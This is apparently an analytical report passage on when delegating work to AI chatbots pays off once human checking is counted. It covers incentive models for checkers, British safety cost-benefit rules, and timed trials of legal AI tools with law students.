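A more reliable AI can lower the employer's payoff. When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the fast worker stops working by hand and delegates without checking. The AI is still less reliable than the worker, so the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Workers who already check the AI's output also have less reason to do so when the AI improves. For a slow worker with a checking ability of 0.2, the best checking effort falls from 0.23 to 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. The overall success rate still rises, from 67% to 70%, because the improvement in the AI outweighs the lost checking.

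An employer can pay people for checking if a log shows that they did it. Paying for accurate results works less well. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, because someone who approves everything is nearly always right. They propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one caught. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them.

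### Where the models can mislead

Huang and colleagues showed how to fit their model to data from one clinician, who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI, but they did not test its predictions on workplace decisions. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 45% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, which implies that checking caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. To fit the model, they excluded cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because the model does not account for false alarms. The model also treats ability as fixed.

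Detection rates vary in practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking factual statements put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment was to accept the AI's confident verdicts and give people the uncertain cases. A user of the break-even rule would therefore calculate separately for groups of tasks with different error rates. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, involving people would add almost nothing to accuracy, though sorting statements into true and false is much simpler than reviewing a legal memo.

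Checkers' skills can also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn mainly from diagnosing AI failures. As failures become rarer, they have to work on a larger share of cases to keep their skill. A detection rate measured when the chatbot was poor may therefore overstate how many errors checkers catch a few years later.

Errors that the checker shares with the chatbot lower the detection rate. Suppose the lawyer replaces the two-hour review with a $5 check by a second model that finds 90% of ordinary errors. If both models share half of the material errors, the check misses that half, and its true detection rate is 45%. The memo then costs about $3,366, far more than writing it by hand.

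An average loss of $20,000 per missed error could mean that every missed error costs $20,000, or that one in a hundred costs $2 million and the rest cost nothing. The rule treats these cases alike, but a small firm might not survive the second. If it delegates 300 memos a year and 3% still contain a material error, its chance of at least one $2 million loss that year is about 9% in the second case. Such a firm should first set a limit on that chance, then compare costs only among the options that meet it. Severe errors do occur. In *GDPval*, experts rated roughly 3% of the GPT-5 answers that had lost to a human's as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm.

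The loss must also include harm to other people. If the law firm would bear only $2,000 of the $20,000 and its client the rest, an unchecked draft would cost the firm $620 and a checked one $761. The firm would then have a financial reason to skip the check, but doing so would raise the combined cost to firm and client from $1,301 to $6,020. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that cheap automation creates this kind of pressure across the economy, leading organisations to use unverified work while hidden risks build up.

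### Duties that limit the calculation

Some duties don't allow a person to trade accuracy for money. A lawyer, for example, must check the citations in a brief even if checking costs more than the expected fine. The required checks are part of the cost of delegating, and the break-even rule applies only to options that include them.

British safety law allows some weighing of costs but gives more weight to safety. Where the law requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", they may reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE has no fixed ratio, but its rules of thumb allow costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, and two to ten times for risks to the public.

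Suppose an extra site inspection costs £400 and lowers the chance of a death by 1 in 10,000. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so the benefit is about £134. The inspection would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. If the employer should spend up to three times the benefit, the limit is about £401, and the inspection is just worth doing. That limit doesn't matter if good practice calls for the inspection, because the checklist rules out using a cost-benefit analysis to argue against statutory duties, justify an intolerable risk, or avoid established good practice without an alternative that is at least as effective.

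### Deciding when the numbers are only ranges

Few users know their error rates precisely. They can still use the rule by testing the lowest and highest plausible value of each input while keeping the others at their best estimates. For the memo, the results might be:

| Input | Plausible range | Cost of delegating | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's error rate | 20–40% | $1,074–$1,528 | $2,200 |
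| Checking time | 1.5–3 hours | $1,151–$1,601 | $2,200 |
| Loss from a missed error | $10,000–$40,000 | $1,001–$1,901 | $2,000–$2,600 |
| Detection rate | 95–70% | $1,006–$2,483 | $2,200 |

The detection rate is the only estimate that changes the decision by itself, so the lawyer should measure it before refining the others, for example by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors, the break-even rate, would find all 11 of 11 planted errors only about 4% of the time, so a perfect score on 11 realistic errors is good evidence that delegation is worthwhile.

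The lawyer should also test the least favourable values of all four inputs together. Delegating then costs $5,804, while working by hand costs $2,600. HSE warns that some inputs to a safety calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. When they are, a narrow result either way means little.

Across the whole range, if delegation is cheaper, the user can delegate, and if it is more expensive, the user should do the work by hand. When the range includes both results and better data would take too long to collect, the user can compare the cost of each mistake. With only the detection rate in doubt, delegating the memo wrongly would cost $283, while writing it by hand unnecessarily would cost about $1,200, so the lawyer can reasonably delegate and keep measuring. For the safety procedure, delegating wrongly could cost tens of thousands of dollars, while writing it by hand unnecessarily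 would waste at most a few hours, provided the person makes no more errors than a checked draft would contain. The competent person should therefore write the procedure until someone has shown that the check catches enough errors.

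## Time saved in practice once checking is counted

The break-even rule gives a different answer for each task. For lawyers, Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking usually uses up most of what AI saves. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his definition, which amounts to

net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

Yuvaraj weighs savings in time, salaries and other resources against the manual checks needed for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and concludes that the net value is often negligible.

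One of his reasons is that a language model has no built-in link to the facts, so a lawyer has to verify everything it produces. Another is that lawyers can't see how the model reached an answer, so they can't check its working. Lawyers also have strict duties of honesty towards the court, and they must check more important documents more carefully. He presents the paradox as a hypothesis in a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025). *Caveat Lector* (2024) had already argued that having to verify each response "largely defies the purpose" of using a model to save resources.

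The weakest step in the argument is the claim that verification costs rise in line with efficiency. The time needed to check a draft depends on its claims and sources, so it doesn't double when a model writes twice as fast. But once drafting takes only minutes, a faster model saves a lawyer almost no additional time. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that checking time limits the saving without necessarily cancelling it.

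### How long it takes to check a citation

Stephen Embry and Melissa Rogozinski, who wrote the Above the Law column, illustrate the paradox with research that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI tool returns an answer with 25 citations, and the lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point. They suggest this could take eight hours or more, or about 19 minutes per citation. That is a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

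| Checking time per citation | Time for 25 citations | Saving on ten hours of research |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 13 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 19 minutes | 7.9 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 24 minutes | 10 hours | None |
| 1 hour | 25 hours | 15 hours lost |

The software company Clio is the most optimistic. Its *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* says that lawyers using tools with linked sources can review the authority behind a claim "often in seconds", but it gives no timing data. Reading a linked decision takes longer than the few seconds needed to open it.

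### What checking would a lawyer do anyway?

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply to Yuvaraj on the Canadian legal site Slaw, argues that lawyers already verify everything, including memos from junior colleagues and drafts from partners, so AI only changes where the checking happens. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no new data or time-and-motion study, and that he gives a single paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. A tool that is useless for research may still save time on other parts of a case.

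These criticisms are fair, but the reply gives no timings either to support its claim that editing a draft of "60% quality" is faster than starting from a blank page. It also states that Yuvaraj judged specialist legal tools by a single start-up, but a practitioner commenting below the reply quotes a passage in which Yuvaraj also calls the AI search functions of Westlaw and Lexis unreliable.

In *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (Dorf on Law, April 2026), law professor Michael Dorf explains why an AI draft needs more checking than a lawyer's own. He accepts that a competent lawyer checks the citations in any brief. But a lawyer who has read the cases may get a page number wrong and will seldom be wrong about what the court decided. With a chatbot's brief, the lawyer can't assume that any citation supports its point, and so can't trust the argument built on those citations. If the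 argument fails, the lawyer has to start again.

Dorf asked Claude a question about when people can sue a state. Claude gave the wrong answer and cited five cases, which he had to read to find out that none supported it. Westlaw's AI tool, Gemini and ChatGPT all got the answer right, but he still had to read the cases they found and check whether later decisions had affected them. About half of Westlaw's answer was irrelevant.

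Dorf compares research with AI to Henry David Thoreau's argument that a walker could beat the train to a town 30 miles away, because the passenger first had to work most of a day to earn the fare. Research with AI likewise requires subscriptions, checking and editing. Dorf doesn't measure the hours these take, and he concludes only that they may use up much or all of the time saved.

Slaw and Dorf together suggest that verification time is better measured as only the extra checking that an AI draft needs, compared with a draft that a lawyer has prepared to the same standard. The Slaw reply claims that many litigators rely on cases they have never read. Checking an AI draft properly would take those litigators longer than their usual work, but much of the difference is reading they should have been doing already.

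### A timed trial with 127 law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two later tools. Vincent AI, now owned by Clio, retrieves legal sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, works through a problem before it answers. The participants were 127 students from two American law schools, and the six tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI.

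LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the most detailed results, from the working paper:

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Improvement in quality, on four of six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the finished work | 3 | 11 |

The published abstract reports that productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five tasks. These percentages don't measure hours saved, so a firm that wants to know how many hours it might save should use the figures for time. Finishing in 37% less time raises output per hour by only 59%, so gains above that must also reflect something else, probably the higher grades.

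Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks, but the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. Neither tool improved the contract, the only task that didn't involve a dispute or advice. The tools therefore helped most with the kind of litigation work that Yuvaraj's argument is mainly about.

The times cover whole assignments, so they include any checking the students did before handing in their work. Neither the published abstract nor LawNext's account reports checking time separately. The hallucinations left in the work show that the checking fell short of what a court filing needs. Students completed about 254 assignments with each tool, so up to 4% of those done with o1-preview contained a hallucination that the student had missed or never looked for. A lawyer who had to find every hallucination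 would have needed more time.

How much more is hard to say. Vincent AI would save 17 to 44 minutes on an assignment that takes two hours without AI. The first four checks on a citation took seven minutes in the *Miranda* example, so running them on two to six citations would use up the saving. However, a lawyer working without AI owes the court the same checks, and Needham reports that work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The extra checking may therefore have been small for Vincent AI and larger for o1-preview.

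Two law firms and the universities helped pay for the trial. The tools' suppliers provided free access but no money. Both tools have since changed or been replaced, and students may check output differently from lawyers whose names will be on the document.

### A trial that told students to check

A second trial at the University of Minnesota built checking into the instructions. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law with Gemini 2.5 Pro in autumn 2025. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft, quotes the design:

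| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five supplied sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz describes the instructions for the first task. Students in the AI group uploaded the sources and had Gemini draft the rule. They were then supposed to read the sources, check the draft against them and ask Gemini about anything unclear. The time for the task therefore included this checking, although some students may have done less of it than others.

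The AI group's summaries were 50% to 70% better and the students finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, which doesn't state how much sooner. The result still counts against the strongest version of the paradox, since students told to read every source were faster with AI than students who read the same sources without help.

The AI group wrote better memos in the third task, after losing access to Gemini, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first summaries, which suggests that a better grasp of the rule carried over. Some of the time spent checking may therefore be useful in itself, because a lawyer has to know the sources before advising a client or answering a judge. The trial lasted only three hours, so it can't show whether years of relying on AI would weaken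 the same skills.

The last task went less well. Students with weak memos often improved them with Gemini, but some strong memos got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left failed to notice when Gemini made their wording less precise, though he calls this speculation. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, because a memo graded generously the first time will tend to get a lower grade the second. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz advises limiting AI use when tired or close to a deadline.

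Checking in this trial was also easier than checking a court filing. The students were given all five sources and had to rely on those alone, so they didn't need to find out whether a case existed, whether a later decision had overturned it or whether other cases contradicted it. In the *Miranda* example, those three checks took 34 of the 60 minutes.

A tool that adds no claims of its own avoids much of this checking. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, found a 30% time saving when software highlighted passages for law students. That is within the range for Vincent AI, and the students had only the original text to read. The main risk is that the software fails to mark an important passage.

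### OpenAI's estimates for 44 occupations

The GDPval estimates by Patwardhan and colleagues cover a much wider range of work, with 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They include scenarios in which the expert uses the output unchecked, reviews a single attempt, or tries repeatedly before doing the task by hand. In the table, a figure below 1 means the model slows the expert down.

| Model | Experts preferred its work to a human's | Speed, no review | Speed, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts |
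|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a task that took an expert 404. Adding 109 minutes of review, and a 61% chance of having to do the task by hand, brings the average to about 360 minutes:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

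With one attempt, the expert saves 44 minutes, or 11%. An expert who keeps trying until an attempt is good enough needs an average of 2.6 attempts and 291 minutes, which saves 28% of the time. Costs fall by about 15% with one attempt and 39% with repeated attempts.

By the same formula, trying a model once saves time only if the expert accepts its work more than about 28% of the time, which is why GPT-4o made the work slower. If experts accepted a newer model's work 80% of the time, one attempt would make them about 2.1 times as fast. If they accepted everything but each review still took 109 minutes, they would be about 3.6 times as fast, and they could save more time only if the output were quicker to check.

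These figures are calculated, and nobody timed an expert working with a model. The experts estimated their own task times, and other professionals reviewed those estimates. The review times come from graders comparing pieces of work, and someone who had to sign the result might take longer. But Patwardhan and colleagues think they may have underestimated the benefit of repeated attempts, since users learn to write better prompts and review the output faster.

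### Budgets and safety documents

All the timed trials above involved legal work, so their results may not apply to budgets or safety procedures. In *FrontierFinance*, GPT-5.4 built financial models far faster than experts, but the reported times don't include repairing its spreadsheets, so the size of the saving is unknown.

For safety documents, Lucian D'Arco's estimate of his own time savings is weaker evidence than a timed trial. Much of the work in a risk assessment also happens away from the desk. In the roof example, a chatbot that did all the desk work perfectly could save at most a third of the 12 hours.

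### Claims by companies that sell legal AI

Suppliers can make time savings sound much larger than those found in the trials they cite. After describing the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, Clio claims that responsible use of AI can "compress hours of work into minutes". The trial found that Clio's own tool cut the time by 14% to 37%, which would reduce a two-hour task to 76 to 103 minutes.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has published more pessimistic views. *AI Said So. Now What?* warns that companies' legal departments absorb the cost of verification without counting it. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, calls the promise of higher productivity "largely wrong", citing research on knowledge workers. Both are opinion pieces, so they carry less weight than a timed trial. A company that sells legal databases may also benefit from stressing how much checking AI needs.

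### Costs that fall on other people

Even an accurate record of a user's own hours can overstate the time saved. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI output to a loan. The principal is the checking that the user skipped, and the interest is the extra work that builds up while the errors remain. Often someone else has to do the checking and the extra work, and the user's record leaves out those hours.

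Suppose a manager saves two hours by sending out a chatbot's report without checking it. If six colleagues each spend half an hour checking the figures, the organisation loses an hour overall, although the manager's timesheet shows two hours saved. If one colleague has already copied a wrong figure into next year's budget, correcting it will take more time.

The legal trials did not measure the burden on opponents, courts and clients, because only graders received the students' work. *AI Debt* offers a framework and reviews evidence from several professions, but contains no new measurement of rework. Its proposals include automated citation tests, a register of work that still needs checking, and rights for the people who receive AI output. A firm could measure part of this burden by having recipients record their own checking and correction time in the verification log.

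People without a lawyer may be the least able to do this checking. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts of AI legal advice that people posted on Reddit, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority described comparing several models, and some asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before acting on it. Most accounts didn't mention verification. Some of those people may have checked without mentioning it, so the study can't establish how many relied on the advice blindly.

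Courts also limit how much time faster drafting can save. In a report published by Lawfare, Curl, a law student at Harvard, argues that legal work can speed up only as far as judges and lawyers can keep up and still provide adequate oversight. If faster drafting leads people to file more and longer documents, everyone may wait longer for a decision even though each user spends less time drafting.

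### Where the paradox holds

The paradox is most convincing when checking an answer requires nearly all the work of producing it. A lawyer who asks whether any court has ruled on an obscure point has to read every case the chatbot cites and then search for those it missed, which is most of the original task. The paradox also holds when a model is wrong so often that the lawyer regularly has to start again, as in the GPT-4o estimate. Schwarcz, whose trials are the best evidence against Yuvaraj, concedes in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026) that with earlier tools, reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work was often slower than doing it directly, or gave worse results.

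The argument that checking cancels out the time saved is much less convincing when the sources are few and already at hand, or when the user knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake quickly. The Minnesota students had few sources, all at hand, and saved time even though they were new to the subject. A lawyer summarising a contract already on the desk is in a similar position.

Neither trial measured how long practising lawyers take to turn an AI draft into something they can safely file. Researchers could test this by having lawyers prepare the same brief with and without AI, starting from an open database instead of a packet of sources. Timing would end only when an independent reviewer found no material errors, and the total would include the reviewer's time. Until then, a firm shouldn't count on the 14% to 37% saving for court filings.
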